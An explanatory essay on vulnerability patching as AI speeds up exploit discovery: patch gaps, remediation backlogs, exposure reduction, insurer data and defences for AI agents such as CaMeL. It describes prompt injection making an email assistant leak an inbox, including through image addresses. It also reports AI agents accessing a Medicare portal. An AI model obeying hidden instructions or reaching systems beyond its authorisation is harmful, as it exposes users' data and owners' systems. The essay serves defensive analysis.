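Attackers can sometimes start before the patch is available to users. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a security fix in the source code before the version containing it ships. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this interval the patch gap. They gave GLM 5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public when each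 version came out.

The model succeeded against all six. It built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company providing the model blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

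In the experiment, the model needed both a published fix and a separate, unpublished flaw to break into the most recent versions of Firefox, because it also had to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched the unpublished flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Developing the whole setup cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after roughly the same spending.

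Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes publicly readable just after one release, an attacker who needs two days to turn it into an exploit has about five days to use it before the next release. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend releasing faster and keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Keeping a fix private helps only until its release, when attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) compares the patch to a roadmap for attackers and uses "patch gap" for the period after release when only some devices have the patch.

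### How long flaws stay open

Patching involves two successive delays, first while the vendor writes the patch and then while operators install it. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) examined exploited zero-days in a database kept by Google's Project Zero team and found a median time to a patch of 9 days and a mean of 34.2. A minority of very slow cases raise the mean. About a quarter of the flaws stayed unpatched for more than 30 days, and one for 834 days.

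*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* uses these figures for the time a flaw remains unpatched after someone detects an attack. The figures depend on the database. In a second collection, kept by a Czech project, 71.3% of the zero-days had a patch the same day, though the difference may come from how the two projects record dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used a different method and found a median close to Google's. Among 59 flaws patched after the first recorded exploitation, the median time from that exploitation to the patch was 7.6 days.

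Operators typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, according to a report by the credit-rating company Moody's that used data from February 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Sistany cites figures from Verizon and Qualys.

| What the figure measures | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a vendor to patch an exploited zero-day | 9 days | Jibunoh and colleagues |
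| Time for an operator to close an item, among items it closed | 9 days | Sistany, from Qualys |
| Time for an operator to fix a known exploited flaw fully | 43 days | Sistany, from Verizon |
| Time for operators to patch known exploited flaws | 87 days | Infosecurity Magazine, from Moody's |
| Time for operators to patch other flaws | 107 days | Infosecurity Magazine, from Moody's |

The nine-day figure from Qualys looks reassuring only because it excludes the flaws that teams never fixed. If a hospital fixes four flaws in nine days each and ignores six others, its median time to fix a flaw is still nine days. Moody's figure gives a better idea of the danger because it shows that half of the known exploited flaws were still open after almost three months.

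Compliance also got worse in 2025. According to Verizon, organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, and the share they left untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Over the same period, the number of instances of these flaws that Qualys counted on its customers' machines rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. If Verizon's percentages applied to those instances, organisations fixed about 137 million of them, 22% more than the 112 million they fixed a year earlier, but the number they did not fully fix rose too.

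### A queue that only grows

Suppose a company receives 120 confirmed findings a week and can fix 100. The 20 left over each week add up to 1,040 after a year. If staff fix findings in order of arrival, a new one will by then wait more than ten weeks.

| Findings a week | Fixes a week | Unfixed after a year | Wait for a new finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 1,040 | about 10 weeks |
| 240 | 100 | 7,280 | about 73 weeks |
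| 240 | 200 | 2,080 | about 10 weeks |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | depends on how evenly the work arrives |

The second row shows what happens if an AI tool doubles the findings and nothing else changes. In the third row the company also doubles its fixes, which keeps the wait at ten weeks but doubles the number of open flaws. If findings hold steady at 120 a week, a company with a backlog of 1,040 would need to fix 140 a week to clear it within a year.

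A team that can only just keep up with new findings can still have long delays, because findings don't arrive evenly. In a simple queue with random arrivals and random repair times, the average time from arrival to repair is 1 divided by the spare capacity, which is the number of fixes the team can make per week minus the number of findings. If the team can make 100 fixes a week and receives 90 findings, the average is a tenth of a week. If findings rise 10%, to 99, the average becomes ten times as long, or one week.

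AI tools can also write patches, but that is often a small part of the work. Sistany says the rest includes checking what else a change might break, adapting the fix to older versions, scheduling a release and getting customers to upgrade. He knows of no published breakdown of how much work each task takes. The big software firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview fixed reported flaws as fast as before while disclosing more than twice as many, so a well-resourced vendor can apparently keep up with the increase. These results don't measure how quickly customers installed the fixes.

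### Two models of the race

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, June 2026) models a company as a network of 260 connected systems. In the model, AI speeds up the discovery of flaws by a chosen factor, each system can fix only so many at a time, and an overloaded team gets worse at identifying the urgent ones. An intruder who takes over one system can move to its neighbours, more easily if they have many unfixed flaws. As discovery sped up in the model, the backlog of unfixed flaws grew and intruders took over important systems sooner.

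Faghani also compared two remedies in a network with a few highly connected hubs, with discovery running at eight times the normal rate. One doubled the capacity for fixes, and the other weakened the connections between systems by 60%, as a company would by dividing its network into segments. A measure of compromised systems, weighted by their importance, was 0.66 with doubled capacity, 0.83 with segmentation and 0.62 with both. Faghani's summary claims that segmentation can work better than faster fixing in such networks, but doubling capacity worked better in this comparison. Perhaps so many systems had flaws an intruder could attack directly that weakening the links between them made little difference.

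The numbers are only illustrative, since Faghani didn't fit the model to a real company. A deeper problem is that a software flaw poses no risk in the model until the defender finds it and adds it to the backlog, which makes discovery look worse than it is. Real attackers find flaws on their own, as the criminals in the document server example did.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) models flaws that appear at random and that either attackers or the defender may find first. The defender patches flaws one at a time, in the order it finds them. Until a flaw is patched, attackers gather to exploit it. Each attacker draws in others and leaves after exploiting the flaw once.

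A defender's spare patching capacity is the number of patches per month minus the number of new flaws per month. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows at a lower rate than both this spare capacity and the rate at which the defender finds a flaw.

The infinite average comes from a few flaws that survive for a very long time. Suppose that each month half of the remaining flaws are patched, while the number of attackers exploiting each unpatched flaw triples. Half as many flaws with three times as many attackers each produce 1.5 times as many exploits as the month before, so each month adds more to the average than the last, and the total grows without limit. In reality, attackers run out of victims. In a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite.

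The condition still explains why equal improvements on both sides may leave defenders worse off. Suppose each attacker draws in 3 others a month and attackers leave at a rate of 2.5. Their number then grows at a rate of 0.5, which is below the defender's discovery rate of 1. If AI doubles both the rate at which attackers draw in others and the rate at which the defender finds flaws, attackers grow at a rate of 6 minus 2.5, or 3.5, which exceeds the defender's new rate of 2. In an example by Cosandal and colleagues, discovery also falls behind even though patching keeps up.

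The paper also derives the best way to divide a fixed budget between discovery and patching when a unit of each costs the same. The defender should first pay for enough patching to match the rate at which new flaws appear, then split the remainder equally between discovery and extra patching. If 8 new flaws appear a month and the budget buys a combined monthly rate of 12, the best split is 10 for patching and 2 for discovery.

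The two models disagree about discovery because each leaves something out. Cosandal and colleagues study the long run, in which the defender eventually finds every flaw and faster discovery can't lengthen the queue of flaws to fix. Faghani includes the initial surge, when a new tool uncovers years of old flaws within months. An organisation in such a surge has good reason to expand its capacity to fix flaws before buying another scanner, but switching off the scanner it has would leave flaws for attackers to exploit.

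### Which flaws to fix first

A company that can't fix everything can still fix the most dangerous flaws quickly. CNA reported on 18 November 2026 that, by VulnCheck's count, about 1.4% (1,363) of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed so far that year were known to have been exploited. At that rate, the company with 120 findings a week would have one or two exploited flaws among them. It could fix these first, within days, even while its backlog kept growing.

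The method depends on somebody having noticed an attack, so it can't protect the first victims. It also depends on catalogues that may record attacks late. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 1,041 of their 3,756 exploitation dates fell on days when someone added a large batch of entries, although the attacks on those flaws had begun earlier, often by years. A flaw that nobody has reported can't be prioritised, however dangerous it is. Prioritising helps against unknown flaws only indirectly, by leaving staff time to investigate odd behaviour.

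Sistany argues that teams fix the easy flaws first and put off those that involve the design of a whole system, such as a misplaced trust boundary. Attackers value these flaws highly because so much else in the system depends on the flawed design. He concedes that there are exceptions, since a memory error in a program that reads untrusted files may be easy to fix and very valuable to an attacker. A company that measures its progress by the number of flaws closed will tend to overlook the serious ones still in its queue, because fixing ten trivial flaws counts for more than fixing one serious one.

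### Government deadlines

Governments can impose priorities on their own agencies. CISA opened its catalogue in November 2021 with 287 entries. Its Binding Operational Directive 22-01 gave US civilian federal agencies two weeks to fix each newly listed flaw, or six months if the CVE identifier dated from before 2021. In June 2026, CISA issued another directive on patch deadlines, 26-04.

A deadline tied to a public catalogue of flaws is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on what an organisation privately knows. The agency and the regulator use the same list, and nobody can claim not to have known about a flaw on it.

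The figures from Verizon and Moody's show how demanding a two-week deadline is. An organisation that takes 43 or 87 days to deal with an exploited flaw would miss it by a wide margin. The figures cover organisations in general, most of which the directives don't bind, so they don't measure how well federal agencies comply. A deadline sets priorities but doesn't give staff more hours, so other work has to wait.

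### The cost of haste

In November 2026, a series of outages disrupted offices, bank accounts and travel. CNA described the causes as unclear, though cybersecurity experts and US officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption. Microsoft alone had addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

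Rushed patching is a plausible explanation for the outages. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told CNA that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. But more patches would bring more failures even if everyone tested them as carefully as before. Investigators would need to trace each outage to a particular change to tell whether the rush or the larger number of patches was responsible.

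Whether to skip testing a patch depends on how easily an attacker can reach the machine. Suppose a hospital needs five days to test a patch. An attack would cost it €5 million, and skipping the tests would raise the chance of a €400,000 outage by 2.5 percentage points.

| | Server open to the internet | Server on an internal network |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack per day | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss from waiting five days | €25,000 | €2,500 |
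| Expected loss from skipping the tests | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Better choice | Patch at once | Test first |

The hospital can lower both risks by installing the patch on a few machines first and keeping the old version ready to restore. It can also mitigate the flaw while it tests the patch.

A patch may also fail to remove the flaw. In a set of older cases, *Talos* found nine vulnerabilities that took developers between two and six attempts to fix correctly. One of them, in the file server ProFTPD, took five attempts, the last 96 days after the first.

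AI-written patches carry the same danger, and AI can produce more of them. Sistany reports that recent research systems produce "plausible" patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some evaluations. A plausible patch stops the known exploit and passes the program's existing tests. Suppose the exploit for the document server uses an image that is too wide. An AI tool might add a check on the width. The exploit would then fail and every test would pass, but an image that is too tall would still get through. Lbath and colleagues treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and want the maintainer or an independent reviewer to confirm that a patch removes the cause.

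They also found less evidence about AI tools for patching than for any other task, so nobody knows how often plausible patches fail in real software. The test flaws were also relatively easy, since each came with a reliable way to trigger it. A vendor could guard against the width mistake by having a second tool attack every patched function with new inputs before release.

### Responding when the system is an AI model

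A company that runs a model on its own servers has several quick ways to respond to an attack, such as one that makes its email assistant follow hidden instructions in strangers' messages.

| Response | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the assistant's keys and access to tools | It can no longer send emails or open files | Emails it has already sent, and any passwords in them |
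| Update the classifier | Blocks messages like the known ones | Attacks with different wording |
| Roll back to the previous version | Removes a weakness that the last update introduced | Older weaknesses, including some the update had fixed |
| Withdraw the model | Ends all use through the company | Customers without a service they rely on |

Revoking access should usually come first. It takes minutes, doesn't require anyone to understand the attack, and lets the assistant keep summarising emails. To revoke access quickly, the company needs a list of every key the assistant holds and a way to cancel each one without shutting down other services. The company can roll back only if it has kept the previous version in working order, along with its instructions and filters.

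Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can no longer withdraw the model or control who uses it, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out. Defenders get some warning because closed models usually reach a given level of skill first. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. An operator who takes the median 87 days to patch a known exploited flaw can complete only about two rounds of patching during that lag.

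Incident responders are also in short supply. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they were strained in October 2026, after the PHP flaws and several other critical disclosures. A hospital that plans to hire outside experts after a break-in may find them all busy with other incidents, but it can reserve their time in advance by contract.

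When an AI agent gets into someone else's system, the response also depends on the agent's operator telling the system's owner. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and better monitoring might have shortened that delay. Another 10 to 40 passed after it knew, depending on when in August it found out. A rule about who must call the affected organisation, and within how many hours, could shorten this second delay, which monitoring can't. Until someone tells them, owners who haven't noticed the access have no reason to close accounts or save evidence. If the portal had kept its logs for only 90 days, as many organisations do, the records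 of 18 June would have been deleted six days after the notification.

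## How much harm can reduced exposure prevent?

Reduced exposure can probably prevent a large share of the harm from unknown flaws. Outsiders can't exploit a flaw in a program they can't reach, and an intruder who takes over an isolated server with little on it can't do much damage. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Insurance data mostly link reduced exposure to less harm, but companies that limit their exposure also differ from others in other ways.

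### The expected-harm formula

The harm to expect from one flaw over a year is the product of three terms:

expected harm = chance that attackers can reach the flaw × chance that someone then exploits it × damage if they do

Reduced exposure lowers one or more of these terms, and nobody has to know which line of code is wrong.

Suppose a hospital's document server has an unknown flaw. The hospital estimates a 40% chance that the flaw is in a part attackers can reach and, if it is, a 5% chance that someone exploits it within the year. Any machine on the hospital's network can connect to any other, so an intruder could move on to the patient records and booking system and cause €10 million of damage.

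Segmentation divides a network into zones and lets only specified traffic pass between them. An intruder confined to the server's zone would cause €2 million of damage, and one who got out would cause €10 million. If one intruder in four gets out, the average damage is 0.75 × €2 million + 0.25 × €10 million, or €4 million. The hospital could also take the server off the internet, which would lower the first term to 10% in this example.

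| | Reachable | Exploited | Damage | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 40% | 5% | €10 million | €200,000 |
| Segmentation | 40% | 5% | €4 million | €80,000 |
| Server off the internet | 10% | 5% | €10 million | €50,000 |
| Both | 10% | 5% | €4 million | €20,000 |

The first two terms are guesses, and nobody can estimate them much more accurately for an undiscovered flaw. But segmentation cuts the expected harm by 60% whatever their values, so the hospital can judge segmentation's relative benefit by estimating only the damage.

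Because the terms multiply, each measure saves less money once another is in place. Segmentation saves €120,000 a year by itself but only €30,000 if the server is already off the internet. If segmentation costs €50,000 a year in staff time, it pays for itself against this one flaw only when the server is still on the internet. It would also contain intruders who got in elsewhere.

Taking the server off the internet doesn't reduce the first term to zero, because an attacker can reach a flaw without connecting to the machine. In the earlier example, the flaw was in a function that opened images. A stranger could email an oversized image to a nurse, who could then upload it to the server from her desk.

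### What the measures cost in use

| Measure | Term it lowers | What it costs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unused software and features | Reach | Somebody may turn out to need them |
| Take services off the internet | Reach | Remote staff need another way in |
| Least privilege | Damage | People wait for permissions |
| Segmentation | Damage; reach for machines in other zones | Staff must write and maintain a rule for each permitted connection |
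| Limit outgoing traffic | Exploitation and damage | Updates and new services fail until someone allows them |
| Hold less data | Damage | Old records are slow to retrieve, or gone |

Removing a feature is the most thorough of these measures because it removes every flaw in that feature's code, known or unknown. The hard part is finding out who uses the feature. Administrators sometimes switch it off for a month to see who complains.

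Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. If the document server runs under an account that can read only the documents folder, the image flaw exposes the documents but not the passwords stored elsewhere on the machine. People who are tired of making access requests ask for more than they need, and few ask to have it removed when they change jobs. Unless someone reviews permissions regularly, excess access will build up again.

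Limits on outgoing traffic work because an intruder usually needs a connection out, first to fetch more tools and later to send stolen files. A document server may need to contact only its vendor's update service and a backup system, so a firewall can block all its other outgoing connections. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) gives similar advice for routers and other network devices, and also recommends that staff investigate any attempt by such a device to connect to the outside. These attempts are a useful warning sign because a router has few reasons to contact an unfamiliar address.

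Any permitted connection is still a possible way out, as the package server was for OpenAI's test agents. An intruder can also send stolen files to a storage service that the company's own staff use.

Keeping less data online limits the harm from a breach even if every other measure fails. A law firm with 200,000 client files, 150,000 of them from closed cases, could move the closed ones to storage with no network connection. An intruder could then copy at most a quarter of the files, though a lawyer who needed an old one might wait a day for it. Deleting the old files would be cheaper, but the law may require the firm to keep them.

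Segmentation tends to weaken over time. Each new application needs connections across zones, and staff under time pressure write rules that allow too much. Segmentation also does little against an intruder who can break into every zone directly.

### Barriers that fail together

Common security advice is to use "defence in depth", placing several barriers in an attacker's way so that a single failure is not enough for an attack to succeed. If three barriers each fail against 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, an attack has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting through all three.

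Now suppose a flaw common to all three barriers defeats them at once 2% of the time, and the other 98% of the time they fail independently as before. The share of attacks that get through is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. This is about 21 times the earlier share, and the shared flaw accounts for nearly all of the attacks that get through.

| Barriers | Attacks that get through all of them |
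|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three with a shared flaw | 2.1% |
| Four with the same shared flaw | 2.0% |
| Two with the shared flaw and one without it | 0.3% |

Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind prevents almost no further failures here, but replacing one of the three with a different kind cuts failures by about 86%. The second row applies to a company with three firewalls from one vendor, or with different products that all trust the same administrator's account. deSouza advises companies to have a second system, built on different technology, for their most critical processes. This is expensive because staff have to learn and maintain both systems.

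In browsers, attackers have found what the barriers have in common. A browser runs the code of each web page in a sandbox, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the page-handling code still has to break out of the sandbox. Charrier and colleagues found that all the sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 went through the operating system or the hardware underneath, for example through a flaw in the software that drives a phone's graphics chip, rather than through a general flaw in the browser's own sandbox.

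The barriers still made attackers work harder. Several of the exploit chains found in 2025 needed three or more vulnerabilities to reach a single goal. Browser flaws made up less than 10% of the year's zero-days. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that the added protections work, though attackers may also have become better at hiding. Stronger layering can also raise the number of zero-days that defenders count, because each attack uses more of them.

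### When the protective product is the way in

Firewalls and remote-access gateways are also software and have unknown flaws of their own. Of the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, 43 were in products for businesses, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation attributed to government espionage groups targeted security appliances and edge devices, the machines that sit between an organisation's network and the internet.

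All three terms of the formula are high for these products. They have to be reachable from outside to work. Spies value them, so someone is likely to exploit a flaw. An intruder who controls one can often reach much of the network behind it. Charrier and colleagues found 14 zero-days in edge devices but think the true number is higher, because these devices usually lack detection software.

The pattern continued in 2026, when edge and security appliances accounted for 14% of all exploited vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). An AI research agent found one flaw in BeyondTrust's product for controlling privileged remote access, which companies buy to limit what powerful accounts can do. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within a week.

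Buying such a product can still make sense. Suppose a company has 20 internal services open to the internet, each with a 1% chance a year of a break-in that costs €1 million. The expected loss is €200,000 a year. The company moves all 20 behind a VPN, a gateway that staff log in to from outside. The gateway has a 3% chance a year of a break-in, but whoever takes it over can reach everything and cause €5 million of damage, so the expected loss falls only modestly, to €150,000. If the company also segments the network behind the gateway, limiting the damage to €2 million, the expected loss falls to €60,000.

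### What insurers' data show

Insurers know which customers had an incident and often which protections those customers had, so their data are a good source for measuring the protections' effects. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each protection, its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* divides the chance of an incident among companies without the protection by the chance among companies with it.

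| Protection | Ratio | Share of companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Aim to patch high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Aim to patch critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

The first two protections reduce exposure, and Marsh McLennan ranked them above all the others, including fast patching. Taken at face value, its figures imply that companies without enforced settings were more than five times as likely to have an incident as those with them.

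That figure is based on a small group, since only 4% of companies lacked the tools. In a sample of 1,000 companies, this would be 40. If 4% of the other 960 had an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would mean about nine incidents among the 40. With five incidents, the ratio would drop to about 3.1. Marsh McLennan also picked the ten highest-ranked protections from a long questionnaire, and the top of such a list usually includes some results that rank high by chance.

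The companies probably also differ in ways the questionnaire didn't capture. Quickly patching critical flaws should matter more than quickly patching merely high-severity ones, yet it has the lower ratio. This is likely because only unusually careful companies aim to patch both within a week, and their other habits protect them too. Marsh McLennan considered each protection separately but notes that companies tend to adopt them together.

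Its results for multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, were mixed. Companies that required it for administrators had slightly more incidents than those that didn't, with a ratio of 0.85. The second check is unlikely to have caused break-ins, and perhaps larger companies, which attackers target more, were also more likely to require it. Companies that required it for remote access, administrators and critical data had fewer incidents, with a ratio of 1.44.

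In a 2025 follow-up, Marsh McLennan reported that companies which rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material incident. Rehearsal can keep a break-in from becoming serious, but it can do little to prevent one. Part of the 13% may therefore reflect how well these companies are run in general, and the same could be true of every ratio in the table.

The insurer At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) shows that VPNs were the entry point in 38% of its ransomware claims in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, among claims where the entry point was known. In data for 2024, At-Bay found that companies running their own VPN equipment were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud VPN or none.

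Company size probably explains some of this fourfold difference. In 2024, At-Bay's customers with revenues of $100 million to $500 million made ransomware claims about 5.5 times as often as those under $25 million. Suppose VPN equipment had no effect on risk, but 80% of the large companies had it and only 20% of the small ones. With equal numbers of each, companies with the equipment would still suffer ransomware about 2.4 times as often as those without it. Size could account for a good part of the difference, and the type of business for some more, since manufacturers had 2.2 times the average rate of ransomware claims in 2025. Size and type of business seem unlikely to explain all of it, because investigators traced so many of the attacks to the VPN itself. At-Bay also sells security services, so it has an interest in the result.

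The same claims suggest that closing one route may prevent less harm than the formula implies. At-Bay had no ransomware claims that began with email in 2025, which it attributes to better email filters and attackers' move to easier openings. Ransomware claims were still about 2% more frequent than the year before. When a criminal group has several ways in, closing one makes it more likely to use another, so the middle term of the formula isn't fixed. Segmentation and smaller data holdings are less affected, because they limit the damage whichever route the group takes.

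A better study would change the exposure of randomly chosen companies. An insurer could offer a free move to another form of remote access to half of the customers that have their own VPN equipment, then compare the two halves' claims over the next two years. Companies that decline the offer should still be counted in the half that received it, because those that accept are probably better run.

### Flaws in the software around AI models

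Companies that use AI models have added a lot of new software to their networks, and much of it is easy to reach. Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). More than 1,500 of them became public in 2026.

Half of the 2026 flaws, 782 by Infosecurity Magazine's account, were in agent orchestration frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise. These programs connect a model to tools and data and carry out the steps of a task. Some steps run code, so an attacker who slips in a hidden instruction or a prepared workflow file may get the framework to run code the attacker chose. A company that doesn't need the code-running steps can switch them off.

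Another 212 flaws were in inference and serving software, which loads a model and answers requests to it. Nearly a quarter of these came from one of two problems. In some cases the program accepted requests from anyone who could connect. In others an outsider could make the server send requests, which gets around a firewall because the requests come from inside. Taking the server off the internet largely deals with the first problem, and limiting its outgoing connections reduces the second.

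As far as Google could confirm, attackers have exploited only a handful of the 2,076 flaws, including two in Langflow and one in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes a company's requests to several AI providers. Google found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of all vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, and at that rate one would expect three or four among 1,500, so the low count doesn't show that attackers are ignoring AI software. Google had also seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure by the end of September, apparently not counting the intrusion at Hugging Face.

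A gateway such as LiteLLM stores the keys to every provider the company uses, which makes a break-in damaging. It can issue restricted keys that give an employee or a program only limited access. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, which covers a later Google report from November 2026, describes an attacker who exploited another LiteLLM flaw to turn restricted keys into full administrator access. Least privilege failed there because the flaw was in the program that enforced it.

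Attackers who take over such accounts often resell the access. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes cases in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and reached $1 million in the worst. A spending limit set with the provider would cap this loss even if the gateway failed. With a limit of $5,000 a day, an intruder who went unnoticed for ten days could spend at most $50,000. However, the company's own AI services would stop working on any day when legitimate use reached the limit.

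### Restricting what an AI agent can do

Developers can't yet make a model ignore every hidden instruction, so operators of AI agents have good reason to assume that some will work. The email assistant in the earlier example could leak an inbox because it could read strangers' messages, access private ones and send mail to anyone. Removing any one of these abilities prevents that theft, and restricting them reduces it.

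| Limit on the assistant | What a hidden instruction could still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It reads only this week's mail | Leak a week of messages instead of ten years | Answers about older mail |
| It writes only to existing contacts | Send something embarrassing to a colleague | Automatic replies to new clients |
| It drafts replies but the user sends them | Mislead a user who doesn't read the draft | Time |
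| It can't open web addresses | Leak data by email, if it can send any | Looking things up |

The last limit matters because a web address can carry data. If an assistant can't send mail but can load a picture from the web, a hidden instruction can make it put a private message into the picture's address. The attacker then reads the message in their web server's log. An operator who wants to control outgoing data has to find all such channels. deSouza recommends narrowly defined roles for every connection an AI system can make.

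Asking the user to approve each action is the simplest limit, but probably the first to stop working. Someone who has approved 50 harmless emails in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely, so it is better to ask only about unusual actions, such as emailing an attachment to a new address.

A more ambitious approach is to separate the model that decides what to do from the one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails and documents and picks out the facts the program needs, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before each action.

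Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the date of the next board meeting in an email and add it to the calendar. The program has two steps, and the email's contents can't add a third step that forwards the inbox. An email with a false date could still put the wrong date in the calendar.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. The defence therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one in twelve. That seems a small loss to accept for an assistant with access to a law firm's correspondence. The loss would be larger for work in which the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do next, such as carrying out whatever requests arrive by email, because the first model has to write its program without seeing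 the requests.

CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its answers. In the prompt injection competition's scenario with the concealed contract deadline, CaMeL would stop the attacker from adding a step that marks the message as read, but the model that reads the mail could still leave the deadline out of the summary.

The guarantee also depends on people writing sensible policies and on the software that enforces them, which may have unknown flaws like the one in LiteLLM. An operator can prepare for such flaws by running a separate copy of the system for each user, with access to that user's mailbox and no other.
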